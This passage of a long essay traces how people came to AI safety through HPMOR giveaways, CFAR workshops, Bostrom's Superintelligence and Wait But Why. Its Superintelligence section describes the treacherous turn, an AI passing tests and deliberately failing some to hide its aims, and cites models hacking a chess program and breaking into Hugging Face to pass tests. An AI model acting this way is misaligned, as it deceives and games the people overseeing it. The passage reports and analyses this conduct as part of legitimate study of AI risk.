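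The pandemic then disrupted most of the plan, because about 450 of the 650 students were due to receive their books at the 2020 IMO in St Petersburg. The organisers postponed the event from July to September and then, as the IMO Foundation's *Virtual IMO 2020* explains, held it remotely, with contestants sitting the papers at exam centres. Samin thought Yagudin's team should have returned most of the money, but there is no public account of what happened to it.

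There is also no published measurement of what the books achieved. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 of the fund's grants from the period and judged that 11 had done at least as well as expected. He published only two of his assessments, neither about the novel. One covered a grant for videos about alignment. Their audience had grown a great deal, but Sempere could not tell whether they had produced any researchers. The same uncertainty would have applied to the books even if every contestant had received a set.

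Samin ran a separate giveaway with his leftover copies, without money from effective altruist funders. In December 2022 he began sending them to winners of Russian and international olympiads in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. The students had to ask for the books, and many also requested *Human Compatible* or *The Precipice*, two non-fiction books that discuss the danger from AI. By 2025 he could contact about 1,500 recipients, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Copies had also gone to public libraries, and about 6,000 were left.

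By then Samin had done almost nothing to follow up with the students who had asked for copies. Some of those still at school had received an email about a fellowship, and a couple of them had won places. He had no time to do more and asked for a Russian-speaking volunteer to contact the rest. Even a careful survey of these students would provide little evidence about whether the novel persuades people, because some had read it before they asked for a copy and others had already heard well-known scientists praise it.

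### Who starts with it and who gives up

The best evidence that HPMOR brings people into AI safety is the testimony of people who say it influenced them. Transformer reports that many of the field's most prominent researchers credit the novel, along with Yudkowsky's other writing, as formative in their decision to join. When Samin asked for help in 2025, a former IMO medallist wrote of having "partially got into AI safety because of reading HPMOR 10 years ago", and called his plan extremely reasonable. The novel is probably only part of the reason in most such cases, since it sends readers on to LessWrong, where they find the argument itself. Samin believes that most Russian effective altruists came by this route, reading the novel first and then the Sequences. He is well placed to know, but he is also more likely than most people to hear from the novel's admirers.

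Another IMO medallist in the same discussion saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers or in treating olympiad medallists as an especially useful audience. People with the background the funders had in mind were therefore divided on the idea.

HPMOR suits people who are young, good at mathematics and used to reading long texts on a screen. Its hero is a gifted child whom most adults underestimate, and many gifted children will recognise the feeling. Students also have time to read late into the night for a week, while a civil servant with two children will probably not get past the first few chapters. It helps to know Rowling's books, although the films are probably enough.

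The qualities that attract these readers put others off. In 2011 *The Atlantic* reported an uproar among fan fiction readers, some of whom thought Yudkowsky's treatment of the original brilliant and others blasphemous. Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch found the story entertaining but "really tedious", and its Harry a know-it-all. William Baude, a legal scholar, thought it the best Harry Potter book anyone had written. They may well be reacting to the same thing, Harry's habit of explaining cognitive science to his teachers.

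Some reviewers were uneasy about the book's purpose. David Whelan praised it warmly in *Vice* but wondered whether it was an academic exercise or a way of promoting a belief system. The essayist Tara Isabella Burton saw Harry's wish to master magic and become a god as a reflection of the rationalists' own ambition to escape human limits and remake the world. Academics who already distrusted alignment could easily have reacted the same way if they were told to start with a 2,000-page Harry Potter novel. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared that old distrust to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

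## CFAR: workshops in person

The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, is a small nonprofit in California that teaches techniques for thinking and making decisions, mostly at residential workshops. Anna Salamon and a few colleagues founded it in 2012, at Yudkowsky's suggestion. MIRI provided its original funding and shared an office with it in Berkeley, according to Isegoria's blog post *The Happiness Code* (2016), which quotes a magazine article.

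Salamon started working on AI risk in 2008, when by her estimate perhaps twenty people were doing the equivalent of five full-time jobs on it. In CFAR's fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, she recalled feeling isolated from almost everyone else because the danger somehow didn't register with them. She wanted CFAR to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less alone. Officially, CFAR had the broader purpose of training people in rationality and making some of them more likely to work on the world's most important problems.

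### What happens at a workshop

A standard workshop lasts four and a half days and has about 25 participants, plus a dozen staff and volunteers. Most of them stay in one large house, usually in shared rooms, and conversations continue over meals and into the evening. CFAR charged $3,900 from 2012 to 2020. It announced new workshops in September 2025 at $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income, with food and lodging included. Participants can ask for a refund if they decide two weeks after getting home that the workshop wasn't worth the money.

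In its early years CFAR rarely advertised. People usually heard about it from co-workers, often at technology companies, or through LessWrong, so the workshops drew much the same audience as the forum, limited to those who could afford $3,900 and spare a week.

Some of the techniques come from psychology. One is the trigger-action plan, which ties a new habit to a specific cue, for example taking the stairs whenever you see a lift. Others are CFAR's own, as it explained in its 2022 workshop invitation. In "double crux", two people who disagree look for a further question whose answer could change either person's mind. If they are arguing about whether to work on AI risk, they might find that they disagree about how soon AGI will arrive, and discuss that instead.

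"Goal factoring" means listing everything an activity does for you and looking for other ways to get each of those things. CFAR (2017) describes how it helped Benya Fallenstein, a doctoral student in Vienna who had collaborated with MIRI but felt unable to leave the PhD for a job there. After a workshop in July 2013, Fallenstein used the technique with a staff member to work out why leaving felt so bad, decided the problems were fixable, and became MIRI's first major research hire after it turned to technical work. The technique is general, but participants practise it on their own problems, and for some, one of those problems was whether to work on AI.

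Afterwards, participants could join a mailing list, come to reunions and more specialised workshops, or return as volunteers. A European reunion in 2018 drew 83 people.

### How a course in reasoning led to AI

Salamon thinks the workshops worked largely through friendships and conversations. Many guests told her they had made friends there for the first time since finishing college a decade or more earlier. The workshops also helped people, at least briefly, to reconsider things they had taken for granted, such as their careers. They did this around staff who were frightened about AI and hoped to find people who could help.

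Victoria Krakovna had given little thought to AI safety before she attended a forerunner of the workshops in 2011. That autumn she moved to Boston for a PhD and got to know local rationalists she had met at the workshop. Talking to them made her take the danger more seriously. In 2013 several of them set up a shared house, and visitors that year included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had both been to a CFAR workshop. Krakovna, Tallinn, Tegmark and two others founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks. At its first AI safety conference she met the leaders of DeepMind, and she later joined the company's safety team. The workshop mattered mainly because it introduced her to people who persuaded her over the following years in Boston.

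Krakovna seems to have been unusual in coming to a workshop without much interest in AI. In 2017 CFAR interviewed some of its most successful alumni and wrote profiles of 22, including 12 who worked on AI safety. CFAR (2017) reports that all 12 knew about the subject before they attended, and that it was already a major focus for eight. For people like these, a workshop was more a way into AI safety work than an introduction to the argument. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematics student in Los Angeles, had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems when he attended a three-week summer programme that CFAR ran for MIRI in 2015. He then finished his PhD in five months and joined MIRI. He thinks he would probably have joined anyway, about half a year later.

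CFAR also tried to count the people it had influenced. By June 2017 it had 894 alumni. Staff judged that 159 of them were on a high-impact path substantially better than their previous one, and that CFAR had played a significant part in the change. Of the 159, 15 had worked at or with MIRI, and 28 had taken concrete steps towards a technical career in AI safety but did not yet have a job or a track record in it. These two groups made up about 5% of all alumni. The largest group among the 159, with 32 people, had mainly given money or planned to.

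About half the alumni did not answer the survey, so the count may be too low. But it could also be too high, because CFAR's own staff decided who qualified and did not subtract anyone a workshop had turned away from useful work. Among people already involved in effective altruism or the rationalist community, 32% qualified, compared with 14% of the others. That fits the interviews, though people already involved may also have been more likely to choose work that CFAR considered valuable.

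### The turn to AI safety

In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on helping people think better about their work on existential risk, particularly AI safety. It argued that the field lacked good collective reasoning more than it lacked supporters. Salamon had trouble explaining how much of a change this was. *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) opened an online discussion of the new policy. In response, Salamon described the right aim as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted that she hadn't found a clear way to say what she meant.

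Some supporters were unhappy. One had greatly enjoyed a workshop that May, but had been willing to go partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. This supporter didn't want friends to associate them with AI safety. Another worried that participants would feel even more pressure to accept the community's view of AI instead of thinking it through. CFAR replied that the general workshops would continue, partly because it valued an independent rationalist community and partly because it needed the income.

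The second objection is hard to dismiss, because a teacher of reasoning who needs students to reach a particular conclusion has a conflict of interest. CFAR had this conflict well before 2016. Salamon wrote in 2025 that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. The announcement at least made the purpose easier for participants to see.

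From 2018 CFAR and MIRI jointly ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of four-day workshops at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. About half the material was on rationality and half on alignment. The two organisations were open about recruiting, and most participants were programmers. CFAR (2019) said in its progress report that 12 graduates had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research, six of them at MIRI, and that the workshops had played a real part in nine of these cases. CFAR and MIRI also continued the summer programme that Garrabrant had attended. The 2019 edition brought 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers to Bodega Bay for 14 days, according to CFAR's *August Newsletter*.

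According to the same progress report, 38 of the 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, two university centres and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI had attended a workshop of some kind. That count includes anyone who attended after deciding to join MIRI. CFAR thought its workshops had helped cause at least 15 of the 66 careers, or 23%, which would still be a lot of influence for an organisation of its size, in a field that was then very small. In the 2020 survey for Open Philanthropy, Rose put CFAR in a "second tier" of influence and found that sources linked to rationalist ideas drew negative responses more often than others.

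### Summer camps for gifted teenagers

CFAR's staff also taught at summer camps for teenagers who were exceptionally good at mathematics. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) first took place in August 2012 and lasted eight days, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The next year it ran for nearly two weeks. CFAR ran the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) in 2018 and made it an independent organisation the next year under Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who had helped start the Czech rationalist community.

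The camps reach much the same teenagers as the gifts of HPMOR to olympiad contestants, but students spend a week or two with the instructors instead of receiving a book. How many later chose AI safety is harder to say, because CFAR's 2017 count lists SPARC and ESPR only as places where adult alumni had gone to work, and any effect on a 16-year-old might take a decade to show up in a career.

### The study of participants a year later

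CFAR also tried to measure whether its general workshops changed people's lives. Its *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) surveyed people about a week before a workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. They were 27 years old on average. Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount, and none got significantly worse.

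The table gives a selection. An effect size of 0.3 means that, a year after the workshop, the average participant would have ranked at about the 62nd percentile of the group as it was beforehand.

| Measure | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Going about projects effectively | 0.45 | Yes |
| Feeling that emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or studies | 0.36 | Yes |
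| Finding new techniques that help | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with friendships and social life | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | -0.10 | No |

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have changed without a workshop. Someone may book a place when life feels stuck and feel better a year later because bad periods tend to end. A proper test would have picked participants at random from willing applicants and made the rest wait a year, but Keys thought that too expensive. A small randomised trial that CFAR ran in 2012 also found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could handle challenges, two of the smaller effects in the later study.

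Keys looked for other signs that the gains would have happened anyway. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age, compared with 0.24 in the study. If people were steadily improving for unrelated reasons, those who answered the second survey after 15 months should have improved more than those who answered after six, but they had not. These checks make ordinary maturing an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that people signed up at a low point, since someone could recover within six months and then stay the same.

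A bigger problem is that nearly all the measures are self-reported. CFAR teaches people to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful, and then asks whether they do. Keys said a workshop might change these answers without changing behaviour, and they belong to the two measures with the largest effects. A control group that stayed at home would not have solved this, because its members would not have learned which answers CFAR likes. Participants who never returned the second survey may also have benefited less. If they didn't change at all, the true effects are about 69% of the published ones.

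The study found no improvement in reasoning itself. In one question, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got this right, and a year later 43% did, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this small. The survey also tested for three other biases but didn't detect them in the group, so it could not have shown whether the workshop reduced them.

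Keys, commenting on LessWrong as Dan, called the standard psychological measures mainly a "sanity check" on whether a workshop has any effect. The results suggest that it probably does, and that people come away somewhat more satisfied and better organised. The study did not try to measure whether they also become better judges of an argument as uncertain as the one about AI.

### The critics and CFAR's replies

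Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR curriculum director who wrote its handbook, is its best-known critic among former staff. When CFAR announced its return in 2025, he wrote in the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He thought some staff had their own, often undisclosed, agendas and sometimes put participants' interests second, third or lower. He also thought this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants, which would still leave up to about 90 of the roughly 1,800 people who had attended by then.

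Salamon denied this. She said that she had always felt a duty of care, and that when she had plans for someone, such as recruiting them into AI safety, she generally told them. Sabien did not describe particular incidents, so an outsider can't settle the dispute. But some of what Salamon wrote a few months later gives his account some support. She recalled that she had been afraid about AI "all the time" and had judged which participants deserved attention largely by whether they might do good safety work, give money or help spread the community's culture. She was too tired to take much interest in what else they knew. Participants who had paid $3,900 to improve their own lives might reasonably have objected to this, though it falls well short of exploiting them.

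Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a logician whom CFAR presented as a success in 2017, had a related complaint. He said its events had often been very helpful, including to him, but had also quite often damaged people's thinking because of how the group worked. Newcomers, he said, had too little say in how the group described itself. Salamon largely accepted this. She now worries that people who get used to following an instructor's odd suggestions about their own minds, on a vague promise that it will help with AI, may later do the same for a cult leader.

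These problems were more acute at the AIRCS workshops, which for some participants were also job interviews. About a quarter of the programme was "circling", an exercise in which people in a small group say what they are feeling towards each other at that moment. Arthur, in *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, wrote that it was awkward to be candid about his feelings in front of people who were considering him for an internship. MIRI turned him down a few days after the workshop. The recruiter disputed parts of the account but agreed that the situation was awkward, and said he tried to deal with it by being unusually open with applicants. Arthur stressed that he had appreciated the workshop overall and that the staff had taken care not to overwhelm anyone with the subject of AI. He thought Salamon had a rule against explaining the danger to people who hadn't asked about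 it, but she said this was only her own habit, with exceptions.

A few participants suffered serious psychological harm. Salamon knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during or soon after a workshop. The first had previously had a milder episode after reading the Sequences. The second, in about 2018, had taken cannabis supplied by another participant. She also knew of one person who had an episode after booking a place but before attending, which suggests that some of the risk lies in who signs up. Two known cases in 1,800 is a low rate, although staff may not have heard of every case. One commenter still found it alarming that training in telling what is real could ever trigger psychosis. Salamon replied that meditation retreats and other intensive courses carry a similar risk. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk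 to a psychiatrist first.

CFAR admitted in its 2019 report that it had been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals, even to its own staff, and that people who knew it well often misunderstood what it was for. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left by then, five said burnout was a substantial reason.

### The pause and the return

CFAR had run about 60 workshops when the pandemic stopped them in early 2020. Salamon had also come to doubt the whole approach. CFAR held four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, then almost nothing for the public until 2025. The LessWrong team, which had operated within CFAR's legal entity, moved to its own nonprofit, according to the team's appeal on Manifund. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* states that as of 2023 there were no active plans for more AIRCS workshops.

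After a small trial at a summer camp in June 2025, CFAR held a full workshop in California that November and scheduled another near Austin, Texas, for January 2026. About two-thirds of the teaching is the old material, and all the instructors work part-time. In the best-liked session in November, participants took turns spending ten minutes on anything they chose while a partner helped as directed. Salamon thought the atmosphere had improved a lot. A fellow instructor told her that, for the first time, he had liked the participants instead of feeling at war with them.

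By the end of 2025, CFAR had recorded about 1,900 attendances at events of four and a half days or more, counting repeat attendees each time. Davis_Kingsley and pregreene (2026) announced another workshop, to be held in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October 2026, in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*.

The revived CFAR no longer aims to recruit people into AI safety or persuade them about AI policy. This has made it harder to fund, since its old donors paid for that work. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and at the end of the year CFAR had enough money for roughly four months. If the new approach can't support itself, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than go back to the old one.

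## Superintelligence: a book for academics, founders and donors

CFAR taught about 25 people at a time. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), published by a university press, brought much the same worry about AI to professors, technology billionaires and philanthropists, most of whom would never have attended a workshop or started reading HPMOR. Bostrom considers what would happen if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves, and how people might survive it. He had set out to write about catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the others and became the whole book, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a profile of Bostrom and his institute.

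### The argument, step by step

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general fields. He considers five ways of creating one. Programmers could write an AI, or scientists could scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. People could also improve their own biology (for instance by selecting embryos), connect brains to computers, or build better networks and organisations for thinking together. He expects AI to produce superintelligence first, but the other paths make him more confident that it will be created eventually. He says only that this seems "somewhat likely" to happen this century.

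He is bolder about what comes next. Someone can have no idea when machines will reach human level and still think they will go far beyond it soon afterwards. Bostrom doubts that this second stage would take decades. It might take months or years, or only hours or days. His reasoning starts from a rough equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential, so a system that doubles its ability in one year doubles it again in the next. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling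 takes less time than the last. But if recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence does, the system improves by only the same amount each year.

A great deal therefore depends on recalcitrance, for which Bostrom offers suggestive examples more than evidence. He imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It could master the contents of the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Its owners could also buy more hardware and run more copies. He admits that nobody can say in advance how hard it will be to improve the underlying algorithms.

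A quick transition could leave one project far ahead of the rest. Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, and finds gaps of one month to five years. Suppose two AI projects are six months apart, and each takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to become vastly superintelligent. The leader would reach that final stage three months before its rival reached the crossover. It could then disable the rival and keep its lead permanently.

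The outcome would then depend on the winning system's goals. Bostrom repeats the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence from his 2012 paper, so he doesn't expect intelligence alone to make a system kind or content with few resources.

Bostrom argues that testing an AI in isolation and releasing it only if it behaves well would not reliably keep people safe, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. A hostile AI that understood its situation would behave as well in the test as a friendly one in order to be released, and would show its real aims only once nobody could stop it. It might even fail some tests deliberately to hide how capable it had become. Bostrom describes a scenario in which, over several years, self-driving cars and military drones have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and everyone concludes from good data that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion stops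 being reliable once a machine is smart enough to know what its testers want to see.

The remaining option is to give the machine good goals from the start, which Bostrom thinks is much harder than it sounds. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If its programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it could put electrodes into people's pleasure centres. Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence might understand that nobody meant this, but its goal would still be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind.

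Bostrom thinks it is hopeless to write out human values in code and more promising to have the AI learn them. In one of his examples, the AI is told to pursue whatever values someone has written on a sheet of paper in a sealed envelope. Until it knows what those values are, it has a reason to find out and to avoid doing anything drastic that the writer might have opposed. But unless the instruction refers to the paper as it was at a particular time, the AI could swap it for one with values that are easier to satisfy.

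### What made it respectable

Readers of LessWrong already knew most of this. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on how close a "village idiot" and Einstein are on a scale of all possible minds. He also discusses coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that Yudkowsky wrote onto a magic mirror in his novel. Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky, Salamon and Fallenstein in the acknowledgements. He and Yudkowsky had belonged to the same online group of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. In Ough's view, the research they later wrote together marked the point when Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia.

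A professor could cite Bostrom without embarrassment. He directed an institute at Oxford, and Oxford University Press published the book with more than 60 pages of notes and bibliography. He thanks the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, alongside Yudkowsky. He avoids the word "singularity" because of its "techno-utopian connotations". In the preface he writes that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and half apologises for all the uses of "possibly" and "might", though he says he placed each one deliberately.

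Despite his modesty, Bostrom says in the same preface that the alternatives in the literature are substantially worse than his own view, including the common view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. His careful wording also affects the book's tone more than its conclusion, since a reader can accept each "might" in turn without considering how the doubts compound.

Reviewers took *Superintelligence* seriously, though several found it difficult to read. The *Financial Times* found some of the language opaque but the case for early work on AI's values convincing. *The Daily Telegraph* called it "a hard read". *The Economist* said much of the book was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but still recommended it. Bostrom wrote the book for a younger version of himself and warned that this might be a narrow audience.

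University teachers found uses for *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) breaks the book's central argument into numbered claims and the links between them, as a philosophy seminar would. Manchester University in Indiana hosts the passage on the treacherous turn under the title *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Computer scientists were slower to be persuaded. Transformer counts Bostrom and Russell among a handful of established academics who brought alignment to the attention of mainstream AI researchers. Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016.

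### How many people it reached

The best figures come from the University of Oxford's *AI*, a submission to a national assessment that helps decide how much research money British universities get, so Oxford had an incentive to show that the book reached many people. Oxford reported that *Superintelligence* had sold more than 250,000 copies by the end of 2020, with translations into 31 languages. It also stated that the book had reached more than 7 million people, but that number equals the views it lists for Bostrom's TED talk, 4.8 million on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube. It is therefore a count of views of a short talk, not of people. Sales are a better guide, although many buyers presumably gave up on such a dense book.

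*Superintelligence* was also a minor bestseller. The Future of Humanity Institute's notice *Superintelligence on NYT bestseller list* (18 August 2014) announced that the book had reached the *New York Times* top 25 for nonfiction e-books. Elon Musk had recommended it on Twitter about two weeks earlier. The American print edition did not come out until 1 September, so Americans who wanted to follow his advice immediately had to buy the e-book. Nick Bostrom's website calls the book's success a surprise, and Musk's recommendation probably contributed a lot to it.

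In his message, Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Booksellers such as NHBS print the quote on their pages for *Superintelligence*, beside a recommendation from Bill Gates, who praised the book in a March 2015 interview with the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Busy people could see from such endorsements that the subject was no longer only for eccentrics.

Praise from famous admirers is weaker evidence that the book changed minds, because some of them already knew Bostrom. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Musk and two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, for discussions before publication. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who reportedly considered the book important, had once rented a room to Bostrom.

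### Founders and donors

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Krakovna had helped to found the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and people worried about where their work might lead, including Bostrom and Musk. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and that summer it awarded grants to 37 projects. Ough describes Musk's money as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. The institute already existed when the book came out, so it would probably have held a similar meeting without it, but the book made it easier for computer scientists to accept the invitation and for Musk to see what his money was for.

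The book's part in the founding of OpenAI is harder to establish. In early 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that the book was "the best thing I've seen" on the dangers of AI. That December he and Musk were among OpenAI's founders. Altman had given a reason for the project in a May email to Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. He wrote that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

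These documents show that two founders knew the book and shared Bostrom's worry, but not that they got the idea of starting a company from it. Bostrom also discusses the dangers of a race between AI projects in a late chapter. Still, his argument can lead to their conclusion, because someone who believes that the first superintelligence may decide the whole future can reasonably want to stop everyone from building it, or can decide to build it before a less careful rival does.

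The clearest example of someone who changed their mind is Holden Karnofsky, a donor who later ran Open Philanthropy. In 2012 he published a long LessWrong post criticizing Yudkowsky's institute. He argued, among other things, that developers could build AI as a tool that offers answers instead of an agent that acts on its own. Bostrom's book has a section on why tool AIs might not be safe either. By 2016 Karnofsky saw AI as a major risk, and the University of Oxford reports that he named the book as one of the things that convinced him.

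Open Philanthropy committed about $115 million to work on risks from advanced AI between 2015 and Oxford's submission. An Open Philanthropy officer told Oxford that Bostrom's research had directly informed its decisions. Karnofsky had also spent years talking with people in the field, so nobody can say how much of the money is due to the book. If a tenth of it was, the book brought in about $46 for every copy sold, nearly all of it through a few readers at one organisation.

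### Wait But Why

Many people got the argument from *Wait But Why*, a blog where Tim Urban explains large subjects to general readers with stick-figure drawings. In January 2015, the month of the Puerto Rico conference, he published a long, humorous two-part post on superintelligence. He drew mainly on Bostrom and on Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects superintelligence to bring enormous benefits, possibly including an end to ageing. The post presented immortality and extinction as the two possible outcomes.

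Urban's post begins with someone from 1750 who visits the present and finds it so strange that he might die of shock. Urban uses the story to argue that progress speeds up, so people who judge the future by the recent past will expect too little change. Bostrom, the main source for Urban's popular version, had deliberately avoided this argument. He writes in his first chapter that his book is not about "exponential growth", and that there are better reasons to take machine intelligence seriously than extending curves.

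Elsewhere Urban is closer to Bostrom. He tells a story about Turry, an AI whose makers want it to write friendly notes to customers in convincing handwriting. Turry gets better at this, seems harmless, and briefly gains access to the internet. Everyone on Earth later dies, and Turry continues turning the planet into notes. In a few paragraphs, the story covers the treacherous turn, the badly chosen goal and the pursuit of resources, which Bostrom covers in several chapters.

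Rose's 2020 survey for Open Philanthropy suggests that the blog did well for something that was never meant to recruit anyone. About half as many respondents first learned of effective altruism or related ideas from the blog as from Giving What We Can, the charity that Ord and MacAskill founded. Some of those who named the blog had read the post on AI, and others one on choosing a career. Only about 4% of respondents first met such ideas in a class at school or university, and fewer did through Bostrom's work, a small share given that Superintelligence is the best-known book on the subject. The book probably introduced people to the idea less often than it convinced those who had already heard it from a friend or a blog.

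### The sudden jump

Ben Garfinkel, one of the most thorough critics of the classic case for AI risk, was a research fellow at Bostrom's own institute from 2018. He argued that the case treats two jumps in AI ability as one. The first is a sudden jump from well below human level to human level, and the second is from human level to superintelligence. Bostrom's reasons for expecting a jump, such as self-improvement and extra hardware, mostly support the second, but the danger he describes also depends on the first.

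If AI abilities instead arrive gradually and unevenly, the world will be full of systems that beat people at something by the time one system matches people at everything. Governments and rival companies will have such systems too, and will have spent years dealing with AI that misbehaves. The most advanced system would then be a little ahead of other machines, rather than far ahead of a world defended only by human minds.

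Garfinkel also questioned Bostrom's account of how AI systems get their goals. In Bostrom's examples, someone writes down a goal and an immensely capable machine carries it out literally. With language models, by contrast, the training that makes a model capable also shapes what it tries to do. A chatbot that proposed paralysing people's faces to cheer them up would fail as a product long before it became superintelligent. The orthogonality thesis leaves open how likely this kind of training is to produce terrible goals.

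Defenders of the argument can drop the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability and keep the conclusion. Carlsmith's six-premise version doesn't need a sudden jump, and neither does Bostrom's example of two projects, in which the transition takes a year. One safety researcher, who had disliked MIRI's approach and entered the field before reading *Superintelligence*, later wrote that the book's arguments needed some repairs to fit systems that learn imperfectly, but that these were not especially hard. Others are more worried about having a field whose members all started with the same book than about any single argument.

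### The book and the AI of 2025 and 2026

Bostrom imagined an AI that would first learn to read well and then quickly read a whole library. Companies instead trained their models on much of the internet while the models were still poor at reasoning. Bostrom had said that this reading would bring sudden improvement only if the AI had not already absorbed the material, so most of the potential for that improvement is gone.

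Bostrom also could not rule out that a lone hacker would make the final breakthrough. By 2025, according to Transformer, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes a secret project in a basement very unlikely. He was more accurate about copies, since a company that owns enough computers to train a model can then run a great many copies of it at once.

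The main open question about speed is whether AI progress will stay gradual. Several companies have been months apart, which is about the gap Bostrom found in many of the Cold War races. He argues that a few months matter little while progress is gradual but could matter enormously after the crossover, when a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, so gradual progress up to now is not good evidence that it will stay gradual.

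The problem of values has been easier than Bostrom expected. Language models learn the concept of happiness from text, so nobody has to define it in code, and GPT-4o gave Thorstad sensible moral reasons for refusing a monstrous request. Bostrom feared that programmers would have to settle a machine's values before it could understand them, because afterwards it would resist any change. Today's models understand a good deal about what people want while their developers can still retrain them. Bostrom's institute had some part in the training method behind this, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ough notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create the method after spending time there.

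Bostrom's distinction between knowing what people mean and caring about it still holds. The models that hacked a chess program to win, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face for help with a test, pursued the result being measured in ways their developers did not intend. These are minor cases of the problem he illustrated with smiles and electrodes.

The treacherous turn is much harder to check, because a system waiting for its chance would look just like a well-behaved one. Researchers have tried to catch models scheming, or hiding their aims from the people in charge. Other researchers, quoted in Transformer, compare this work to studies from half a century ago in which scientists convinced themselves that apes had learned language. They point out that most of the papers were written by a small group of people who already expect dangerous AI and may read too much into odd behaviour.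 These critics take the risk seriously and want better experiments. The misbehaviour found so far was mostly clumsy enough for people to notice, so it is weak evidence about a system that could hide it well.

In his next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom turned from the dangers of superintelligence to how people would live if it arrived safely and solved their practical problems. In 2026 he argued that, for people alive today, building superintelligence is like having a risky operation for a fatal disease, since without it they will all die of something anyway. On many assumptions, this favours moving quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He had already written in a section of *Superintelligence* that concern for existing people favours speed. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants nobody to build superintelligence at all, as he argues in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,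 his 2025 bestseller with Nate Soares.

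## 80,000 Hours: career advice

Many people come to 80,000 Hours to decide what to do for a living, unlike readers of *Superintelligence*, who knew they were opening a book about AI. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded the organisation in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the length of a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It gives free advice on how to use those hours to help others, and it now believes that most of the very best ways to do so involve AI.

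### From a career question to AI

The organisation's career guide begins with what makes a job satisfying. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the newest edition, *80,000 Hours*, Todd considers "follow your passion" misleading advice and tells readers to "get good at something that helps others" instead. A reader who agrees then has to decide which of the world's problems to help with.

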